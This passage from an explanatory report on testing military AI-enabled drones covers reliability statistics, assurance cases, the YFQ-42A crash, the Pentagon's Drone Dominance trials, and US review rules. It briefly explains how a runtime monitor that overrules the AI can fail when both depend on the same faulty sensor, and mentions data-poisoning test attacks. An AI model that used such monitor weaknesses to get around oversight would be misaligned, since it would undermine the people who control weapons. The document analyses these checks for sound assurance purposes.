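Suppose the drone has also made 1,000 flawless simulated flights, and engineers judge these to be worth 100 real ones. The team then needs 129 real flights. If the simulated flights are worth just 20, it needs 209. Choosing between 100 and 20 requires judgement, and a developer who wants to save money has a reason to choose the larger number. If the simulator omits snow, its flights should not count towards the number needed in snow, however many there are.

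The Department of Defense recommends using many cheap simulations to find the conditions in which the AI starts to perform poorly, then checking those conditions with a few real flights. To estimate average reliability from these deliberately difficult flights, the team has to weight each result by how often its conditions will occur in service.

### Assurance cases

*Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, says that testing AI in all foreseeable operating conditions is infeasible and no substitute for careful development. It says developers should set clear performance targets for AI components, show that the components meet them with a confidence that matches the risk, and account for the uncertainty when estimating risk.

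An assurance case uses this evidence in a structured argument that the system is safe and fit for its purpose. It begins with a claim, such as "a runaway drone will not leave the test range". The team divides this into smaller claims: the drone detects that it has left its route, the termination system stops it, and it comes down inside the boundary. Each needs evidence, such as bench tests or a calculation of how far the drone can glide. The team also looks for "defeaters", facts that would undermine the argument. One example would be that the drone and the range's tracking equipment rely on the same satellite signal.

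An assurance case can make the amount of testing manageable by splitting one reliability claim into two that can be tested separately. Suppose a drone may make at most one dangerous manoeuvre per 100,000 hours. Testing the AI alone would take 230,000 hours without a dangerous manoeuvre. If a separate monitor stops 99.9 per cent of dangerous commands, the AI can issue one every 100 hours and the drone will still meet the target. The team could support the claim about the AI with 230 flight hours without a dangerous command, and the claim about the monitor with 2,302 successful trials, many of them on a bench. Each claim would have 90 per cent confidence, so the combination would have at least 80 per cent.

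This calculation is valid only if the monitor works as well on the commands the AI is most likely to get wrong as it does on others. If the monitor and the AI use the same faulty sensor, the monitor may miss nearly all of the AI's wrong commands. The British regulator recommends monitors built by traditional methods and, for early applications, models that stay fixed after training, both of which make the argument easier to check.

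Assurance cases have drawbacks too. According to the Department of Defense, they take a lot of work, can become hard to manage, and offer no easy way to calculate overall confidence. They can also contain mistakes, such as the incomplete software description in Watchkeeper's safety case.

### Why 80 per cent can be enough

For an expendable drone, 80 per cent mission reliability can be a sensible choice. If a drone costs $1,000 and succeeds four times in five, each success costs $1,250 on average. A version with 95 per cent reliability would be cheaper per success only if it cost less than about $1,190. Showing 95 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence would also take 45 test flights without a failure, compared with 11 for 80 per cent reliability.

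A unit can also launch more drones, but this helps less when a single cause can make them all fail. If a jammer stops every drone in one attack out of ten, and other failures bring each drone's overall reliability down to 80 per cent, three drones have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The chance would be 99.2 per cent if their failures were independent. Even sending 100 drones would not raise the chance above 90 per cent, because the jammer would still stop all of them in one attack out of ten.

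Sending more drones makes a mission more likely to succeed, but it also raises the risk of a dangerous failure. A mission can succeed if only one of three drones works, while the launch crew is safe only if none of the three explodes beside them. If each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding at launch, sending three raises the risk to almost 3 in 1,000. An army that launched 10,000 such drones could expect ten explosions. If it accepted the same 20 per cent failure rate for safety as for missions, it could expect 2,000 explosions.

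It would take 23,025 trials without such an explosion to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that it happens at most once in 10,000 launches. Nobody would launch that many complete drones for a test, but engineers can cycle a simple arming switch thousands of times on a bench, then test samples after heat, vibration and rough handling. The Military Aviation Authority calls for weapon release to be assessed per event as well as per flying hour. A buyer can therefore accept a cheap camera and an imperfect recognition model while insisting on a separate, well-tested mechanism that keeps the warhead safe until the drone is clear of its crew.

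## What recent trials, crashes and combat use have shown

Estimating reliability requires counts of attempts and failures, which are scarce for the newest military drones. After an accident with an aircraft in service, the US Air Force can appoint an investigation board and publish its report, as it did for the Reaper that came down in the desert in 2025. For prototypes and cheap attack drones, outsiders must rely mostly on company statements, official summaries and press interviews.

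### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off near its manufacturer's airport in the California desert. General Atomics built the uncrewed jet for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). After a joint review, the company and the Air Force blamed an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Engineers changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the change, and flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

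The error was in the flight software, which handles basic flying. The mission AI, which tells the flight software which manoeuvres to perform, is separate software supplied by Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). The crash is therefore not evidence about the mission AI's reliability, but it still matters for AI-enabled drones because designers usually treat conventional flight software as the part they can trust. A runtime monitor that overrules the AI may need the same flight software to fly the backup manoeuvre, and if that software has the wrong value for the aircraft's centre of gravity, the backup may fail too.

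In an interview for *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), David Alexander said that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but that the YFQ-42's was a new design for fighter-like manoeuvres and had flown only about 43. The new autopilot uses non-linear inversion, which starts with the motion the aircraft should make and uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that should produce it. If the model has the wrong weight, the controls will move by the wrong amount.

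Suppose a jet weighs 3,600 kilograms but its autopilot is configured for 3,000. Stall speed rises with the square root of weight, so the jet will stall at a speed almost 10 per cent higher than the autopilot calculates. If the centre of gravity is also 10 centimetres further back than the configured position, the effect on pitch is like hanging a 90-kilogram weight from the tail, 4 metres behind the centre of gravity. The autopilot may have time to detect and correct the unexpected motion at high altitude, but it has much less time just after take-off, when the jet is low and slow.

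These figures are invented, because the public accounts do not include the real ones. The accounts leave out how large the error was and whether it came from a wrong input, such as the fuel load, or from the calculation itself. They also omit what happened in the aircraft's last seconds and whether anyone had tried wrong weights in simulation beforehand. Without these details, other manufacturers cannot easily check whether their software has the same weakness.

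Checking acceleration during the take-off run might catch some errors of this kind. If the jet should accelerate at 4 metres per second squared but reaches only 3.3, either it is about 20 per cent heavier than the weight used in the software or the engine is producing too little thrust. Both are good reasons to abandon the take-off. The check would not reveal a misplaced centre of gravity.

Forty-three flights is also a short record. If all of them had ended safely, they would have supported a reliability of about 95 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. With one crash, the figure falls to about 91 per cent. Even this estimate is doubtful, because Alexander spoke after flights had resumed and the total may include flights with the corrected software. The standard autopilot's millions of hours don't help, because they were logged with different software.

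Alexander explained that "the customer says move quick, and we're moving quick". The Air Force said its response to the crash validated its policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. That policy is reasonable for an uncrewed prototype over a desert. But the Air Force planned to choose a design for production by the end of September, about four months after flights resumed, which left little time to look for related faults.

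Later in the year, a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Releasing a missile of roughly 160 kilograms suddenly changes an aircraft's weight and usually its centre of gravity. The firing is therefore a relevant test of the repaired autopilot, although it covered only one combination of fuel, weapons and speed.

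### Linking software from different suppliers

When companies split a vehicle's software between them, as in the combat-drone programme, each may leave the other to test the connection between their parts. Two accidents with US Navy drone boats in 2025 suggest what can go wrong. According to a Reuters report carried by TRT World, one boat stalled during a test off California, and a boat from another manufacturer hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water.

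Videos show the collision, but the evidence for its cause is weaker. One unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. Two other unnamed people said the Pentagon had paused its contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

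Even without knowing the exact cause, drone testers can freeze, delay and restart each supplier's software in turn while the other keeps running, then check what the vehicle does. A controller that keeps carrying out the last command it received may be safe in open air but dangerous on a runway. Testers should also check that an aircraft being towed on the ground ignores a command to open the throttle.

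### The Drone Dominance trials

The Pentagon has released more figures about Drone Dominance, its programme to acquire more than 200,000 small drones by 2027. So far the programme has focused on cheap one-way attack drones, most of which a pilot flies using a live camera view. Soldiers and marines fly competing companies' drones in trials called Gauntlets, and the results determine which companies get orders.

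Twenty-five companies entered the first Gauntlet, at Fort Benning in Georgia in early 2026, according to Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, though other accounts list 26. About 60 military operators flew roughly 800 sorties. The longest strikes covered 10 kilometres, without jamming (Defense Daily, *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*). But officials quoted in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) said only 24 per cent of the drones got that far.

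Some of the failures may have had little to do with the aircraft. Pine trees weakened the radio signals, the weather varied, and operators flew unfamiliar drones after only two hours of training. These conditions made the test more realistic, since soldiers will also fly among trees, but harder to use for telling why a particular drone failed.

The British company Skycutter came first with 99.3 points out of 100, using a drone developed with the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall. Neros, from California, came second with 87.5. Six of the 11 winners scored between 70 and 73, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. The scores combine mission results with the operators' opinions and each company's production capacity, so they are not hit rates. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports that officials warned the ranking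 was "not a statement about the best drones in the industry".

Skycutter's drone trailed a fibre-optic cable, which carries commands and video as light. Radio jammers cannot block the signal, and trees do not weaken it. The cable adds weight and cost, but it was a considerable advantage in a test with obstructed radio links. Many of the other successful attacks used software to steer the drone over the last part of its approach.

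The Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* reports that 49 companies brought 79 types of drone to a June qualifying event for the second round. Nineteen companies then took 23 types to Fort Carson, Colorado, where operators flew 1,858 sorties. Officials reported that all 11 types they evaluated at long distance "made it to 15 km".

The earlier 24 per cent counts individual drones, while this figure counts types of drone, so the two can't be compared directly. The official statement would still be true if each type had reached 15 kilometres on only five of its 20 flights, a success rate of 25 per cent. The drones probably did improve, because every type reached a greater distance than most drones had in the first round. But the organisers had also eliminated weaker entrants in June, and they had planned to give operators four days of practice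 instead of two hours.

The second round also included jamming. The original plan called for electronic warfare against control links and satellite navigation throughout the missions, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* (2026). But the drones instead faced jamming and other counter-drone systems in separate lanes, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. The 15-kilometre flights may have taken place without jamming, so a buyer cannot assume that the drones can fly that far when jammed.

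Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian maker of jammers, was one of the three companies that played the enemy. It says its equipment jammed drones in the trials and intercepted their video, which could show an enemy where a drone is heading. But it did not publish how many drones it stopped, which types they were or how often it failed, according to Channel 24's *Украинские силы РЭБ подавляли сигналы дронов на военной базе США*.

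The winning drone makers were no more specific, and their statements in Terrill (2026), *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, include no hit rates. Perennial Autonomy, which came first in long-range strikes, said its systems had "proved their operational reliability under heavily contested conditions". Neros, which won the close-quarters category, said that if communications fail, its drone could fly itself to a target chosen by the operator. The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial, out of about 60,000 planned from this round.

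None of these accounts includes the number of hits and misses for each drone, though the trials were large enough to produce useful figures. Each type made an average of about 81 flights in the second round. If these were split equally between day and night, with and without jamming, there would be about 20 flights in each of the four conditions. Twenty flights without a failure would show with 90 per cent confidence that a drone type is at least 89 per cent reliable, which is more than enough for an expendable drone.

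### Heat and lost links in the Mojave

In July 2026, soldiers tried some of the same kinds of drone under different conditions during a ten-day US Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California. They flew the Neros Archer, Anduril's Bolt-M and Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1 against a simulated enemy. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) quotes soldiers by name, so their accounts are easier to check than anonymous ones. The soldiers describe their experiences but do not give success rates.

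The Bolt-M overheated. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett said it got hotter the longer it stayed in the air searching for targets, and that keeping it moving helped. A drone whose fail-safe is to hover until its lost radio signal returns could therefore overheat too. Testers should run this hover procedure for its full length at the highest permitted temperature, with the computer and camera working normally.

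Anduril acknowledged the overheating and said it was speeding up changes to procedures, software and the drone's cooling. Bennett also wanted better optics for identifying targets. The company replied that better sensors are often heavy or expensive, and that it had to balance them against the cost of a weapon that armies expect to lose.

Ridges and competing radio frequencies interrupted the links to some drones. Scouts using the Archer sometimes had to carry its antenna up a hill to reconnect, which could expose their position. Jamming disrupted the video until the operators flew higher.

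Soldiers often flew the drones much shorter distances than the manufacturers advertise. Bennett had flown the Bolt-M less than half its listed range of over 12 miles (19 kilometres). These short flights are weak evidence against the advertised ranges, because the drones shared their airspace with other aircraft and the soldiers chose to make more, shorter flights.

The Army kept the manufacturers' staff out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage without them. This made the test more realistic but faults harder to diagnose. When a soldier reported a 30-second delay with the Rogue 1, Teledyne called the report "suspect" and said the operators had received very little training. Either a fault in the drone or the operators' inexperience could plausibly explain the report, and flight logs could help show which. Army evaluators combined soldiers' comments with system data, but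 they concentrated on the Army's new command network and had no results to share by August.

### What onboard guidance changes in Ukraine

Ukraine has extensive experience flying small attack drones against jamming, but much of the published detail comes from companies that sell them. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a contest over radio frequencies in which operators exploit brief gaps in the jamming. A drone that depends on its pilot until impact needs such a gap to last through the final approach, when it is also descending and hills or buildings may block the signal.

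Onboard guidance means a drone needs its link to the operator for less of the flight. In one version of Skyfall's Shrike, the operator can select a target up to a kilometre away, and the drone then steers itself towards it even if jamming cuts the link, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. At 25 metres a second, the last kilometre takes 40 seconds. A lorry moving at 10 metres a second could travel 400 metres in that time, so the software has to keep tracking the target rather than fly to a fixed point.

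How much this improves the success rate depends on why drones were failing before. The following example uses invented numbers for 100 drones piloted by radio.

| What happens | Drones | Could onboard guidance prevent the failure? | Could a fibre-optic cable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component fails | 15 | No | No |
| Weather ends the flight | 10 | No | No |
| Jamming cuts the link before the pilot picks a target | 25 | No | Yes |
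| Jamming cuts the link during the final approach | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| The drone hits its target | 25 | – | – |

Onboard guidance could at best double the number of hits, from 25 to 50. A fibre-optic cable could raise the number to 75, if the cable never broke and its weight caused no other failures. Better motors and batteries could save up to 15 drones that neither method helps. If most of the jamming happened far from the target, onboard guidance would add far fewer hits. A claim that onboard guidance doubled one unit's success rate may therefore be true but not apply to another part of the front.

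The manufacturers' accounts do not divide failures by cause in this way, so we can't tell from them how much jamming, weather and poor components each contribute. Delivery figures don't show how many drones reached their targets either. The Danish company Renegade had delivered 10,000 of its Nightmare drones to Ukraine by February 2026 and says it changes the design within days of hearing from operators, which is good evidence of demand and rapid development only.

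Another manufacturer, Ukrainian Defense Drones, began producing an automatic guidance system for its interceptor drones in March 2026, after three successful interceptions in tests. Even if those were the only three attempts, they would show with 90 per cent confidence only that the success rate is at least 46 per cent. Starting production on so little evidence can still make sense in a war, because the alternative is a drone without the system and every combat flight adds to the evidence.

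Combat results also go out of date. The share of drone components that Ukraine imports from China fell from 90 per cent in early 2024 to 38 per cent in mid-2025, according to a report by Ukraine's Snake Island Institute cited by Inside Unmanned Systems. A drone with the same name and shape may now have a different radio, motor or camera, and the enemy's jammers have changed too, so its success rate from 2024 would be a poor guide to how well it works now.

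## The decision to field a drone, and testing after it

Officials must decide whether the hit rates and fault reports from trials justify giving a drone to soldiers. After each software update, they must also decide which of those results are still valid. Most of the rules for armed American drones are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that also covers when a drone must break off an attack. The 2023 edition sets out a sequence of reviews. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered an update to the directive.

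### Four reviews

An armed drone may have to pass four reviews before it enters service.

| Review | What officials decide | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test | Is the drone effective and suitable in realistic conditions? | Flights by military users |
| Safety review | Are the remaining hazards acceptable? | Hazard analysis and tests of safety features |
| Legal review | Does the weapon comply with domestic and international law, especially the law of war? | The design and its intended use |
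| Senior review | Can commanders exercise enough judgement over the use of force? | Test results, training, procedures and the legal review |

A good result in one review cannot make up for a bad result in another. A drone might hit 95 per cent of its targets and still fail the legal review because it cannot tell an ambulance from an army lorry.

The Department of Defense requires the senior review only for autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials must approve the weapon at the first review: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. At the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and all three must approve.

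The drone may not be finished at the first review, so officials look at the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they need a completed legal review and results from realistic tests that include possible enemy actions. The tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The programme also needs a way to detect changes in the operating environment, the incoming data or how soldiers use the weapon.

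Much of the early work needs no senior approval, because formal development usually begins after engineers have completed a preliminary design. This makes sense, because officials cannot judge a design before engineers have worked it out. In 2023 Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase or prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. But a programme cannot avoid the second review by calling its drone a prototype, because "fielding" covers any operational use, however the military acquired the weapon.

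### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon. The examples apply its definitions on a plain reading.

| Example | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers an attack drone by camera until impact | No | The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand |
| A drone homes in on a lorry that its operator selected | No | The weapon is semi-autonomous |
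| A drone searches a valley and attacks any tank of a given model | Yes | The software selects the target |
| A supervised system shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No | It defends people against urgent or massed attacks |
| A supervised system protects an uncrewed boat from attack drones | No | It defends a deployed uncrewed vehicle |
| A drone finds and jams enemy radars by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

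The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a particular formation of four tanks, but not a type of tank. A small software change can therefore greatly affect which approvals a drone needs. If an update lets a drone look for another tank of the same model when it loses the one its operator picked, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Whether the three officials review a drone like this one depends on that definition.

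The exemptions for supervised systems assume that an operator can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Jamming can remove that ability. The exemption still makes sense for a system designed to stop firing when it loses its link, but one designed to keep choosing targets is hard to describe as supervised, and its developers would be wise to seek senior approval.

In urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. The duties to test the weapon and to review its legality appear in other parts of the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require a full review afterwards, so an emergency waiver could become permanent.

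### Testing again after an update

The Department of Defense requires further testing of any change made to a drone after its initial operational test, to make sure the change has not weakened critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools where they can. For example, a simulator could send arming and firing commands in the wrong order overnight and check that the updated drone still rejects them.

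Testers must also look for new operating states. A simple drone might have six: cruise, search, attack, lost-link hold, return and landing. A table called a state transition matrix records which states can follow which. Six states allow at most 6 × 5 = 30 transitions. If an update adds a seventh state, in which the drone circles while it waits for a jammed satellite signal to return, the maximum rises to 42.

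Each new or revised state needs its own tests if the Pentagon's central test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, calls for them. Testers could make the drone enter the new circling state from cruise, during an attack and with a low battery. They should also check that it cannot go straight from circling to attack if the designers meant to forbid that transition. Changes to the matrix may require another operational test of the whole system.

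This method works well for conventional code but can miss a change in a learned model. If engineers retrain a recognition model, the drone may have the same seven states and the same transitions but mistake a different set of vehicles for tanks. The general duty to test changes still applies, but comparing the two matrices would not show this change.

A drone also needs a new senior review when the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. This can happen even if its software stays the same. For example, a navy with approval to use a drone over open sea would probably need a new review before using it over a port. The directive does not define how large a change has to be, so a programme that updates its software every week needs to agree on limits in advance.

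### The types of AI that the test manual leaves out

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets out the procedures for operational tests of AI. Besides its rules on hidden test data, it requires each programme to decide which events will trigger new tests after fielding. Test plans must record when, how and how often engineers train the models, including any training during the tests, since this could change the model partway through a test.

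The manual also calls for test attacks on the AI, such as data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data that developers use. Testers have to find out whether users notice signs that the system has left its expected range of performance, because those signs may give the operator the only chance to intervene.

The December 2024 edition leaves out reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. Testers can check each answer from a supervised learning system against a label, but reinforcement learning often has no single correct manoeuvre at a given moment, so testers have to judge whole flights.

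A drone might use one model that learned to recognise vehicles from labelled photographs, another that learned to manoeuvre by trial and error, and a language model that turns the operator's instructions into a route. The manual gives guidance on testing only the first. If the drone is armed, Directive 3000.09 still requires rigorous testing of all three. If it is unarmed, the directive does not apply, and the programme has only more general test rules to follow.

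Programmes should check the Pentagon's current list of issuances before relying on the 2024 edition, since a revision could change its scope.

### The order to update the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with annual reviews after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September.

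By early December there was no obvious news coverage of a new directive, though the Pentagon could have completed one quietly. In April it approved new targeting doctrine without disclosing it publicly, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. That doctrine envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. But the 2023 directive is public, and unless a new edition replaces it, the reviews it requires still apply.

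The White House memorandum does not specify whether the reviews should become stricter or looser. It criticises "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations but also calls for rigorous testing. It requires that no company be able to materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help testers, because a manufacturer could not quietly install an update that invalidates earlier test results. The memorandum also ordered officials to submit standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, which may eventually help fill the gap in the manual.

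Congress could make the existing review process harder to remove by writing it into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would do this and create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could let one drone team learn from another's accident. That is difficult with the YFQ-42A crash because public accounts of it are sparse. The rules come from a Senate committee, and the final law may leave them out.

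### Who will run the tests

The same bill would give the central test office the job of ensuring that these weapons work against enemies who adapt. The office has lost much of its capacity to do so. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut about three-quarters of its civilian positions, while the list of programs it oversees shrank by only about a third in a year. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

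These cuts affect fielded drones as well as new ones. Much of the testing the directive requires after an update takes place "as directed by" this office. If its staff have no time to examine an update, they may not ask for the extra tests.

Monitoring after fielding also looks uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the GAO, which surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is too few to estimate a rate for the rest. But a team that has not planned for monitoring may not design its drone to record the necessary data. The Pentagon division that helps teams with responsible AI had filled only three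 of its ten authorised positions by February.

Hegseth is moving drone testing to new organisations. On 30 September he created Project Agincourt to prepare a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring together the services' scattered drone efforts. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Pentagon's new drone office is responsible for technology development and developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment.

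A task force that both tests and deploys drones has the advantage that its testers will know how soldiers use them. It also has a conflict of interest, because pressure to deploy a drone gives it less reason to report that the drone is not ready. An outside organisation could reduce this risk by choosing the test conditions or checking the raw results.

Project Agincourt's leaders say that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the military expands, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Their October letter gives no start date for operational testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they want the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027 and plan to send Trump their choice of commander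 by 7 January. Support for the command in Congress is doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The project's leaders say Hegseth can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary laws.

### Code written by AI

AI can now write updates faster than people can check them. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, so that if they learn a model makes a particular mistake, they can find the other code it wrote.

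The rule suits flight controllers, geofences and runtime monitors, whose code a person can read, but following it could take a lot of work. Engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the X-62A's dogfighting programme. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to read that much code. A team in a hurry might approve changes without reading them carefully, so automated tests are still needed.

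Code review is much less useful for a retrained recognition model, because retraining changes millions of numbers inside the model but may not change the code that runs it.

### How Britain compares

British policy requires "appropriate human oversight" of military AI, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both phrases leave officials to decide how much human involvement a particular weapon needs, so neither gives a tester a measurable limit.

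Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 obliges it to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol and conducts its legal reviews under its own policy. The Pentagon could therefore change the American procedure by issuing a new directive, while Britain would still have the treaty obligation even if its government rewrote its policy.

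The two countries also emphasise different technical safeguards. Britain's Military Aviation Authority recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, which keeps test results valid for longer. The American directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the AI with new data. A drone could satisfy both if its model stayed unchanged in flight and engineers installed only tested updates on the ground, but faster updates would leave testers less time to examine each one.

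### The dispute over speed

Pentagon leaders argue that slow approval is dangerous too. The department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said drone warfare in Ukraine had caught the United States "flat-footed", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. He put the American stockpile at about 500,000 drones, while Ukraine expects to build eight to ten million this year.

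Waiting to field a drone can do great harm. Suppose 50 attack drones approach a base each month, and its existing defences stop half of them. If a new interceptor would raise that to 80 per cent, a three-month delay lets another 45 drones through.

A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September applies this reasoning to counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main changes:

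- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.
- The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should complete weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- Officials should issue interim or conditional approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk.

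Reusing a safety review is sensible when a second one would be identical, because repeating it is unlikely to find much. Deciding whether an update is a material change is difficult, especially for a learned model. The memo also requires a signed explanation for each refusal. Published summaries mention no such requirement for approvals, so an official with doubts may find it easier to approve. Under its stated limits, the memo does not authorise breaking the law or compromising safety, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

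The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* asks lawmakers to include safety rules in the annual defence bill. The main argument against shorter testing is that soldiers find the faults that the tests miss. If a fault appears on one flight in 100, a 100-flight test has a 63 per cent chance of revealing it, while a 30-flight test has a 26 per cent chance. Soldiers who then make 10,000 flights will encounter the fault about 100 times.

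The Air Force defended its approach after the YFQ-42A crash by saying that it accepts risk in testing to avoid risk in operations. This is a good reason to fly bolder tests with uncrewed prototypes, but it does not answer this objection, because it depends on finishing those tests before soldiers rely on the drone. Combat performance is the most realistic evidence available, but it is a poor substitute for those tests because it arrives after soldiers have taken the risk, and a drone that never returns may leave no record of what went wrong.

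How much testing a programme can safely cut depends on what an undiscovered fault would do. If the fault would make a cheap drone miss its target once in 100 flights, soldiers under attack may reasonably want the drone now. An interim approval could let them use it while other testing continues, provided the tests of its arming system are complete.
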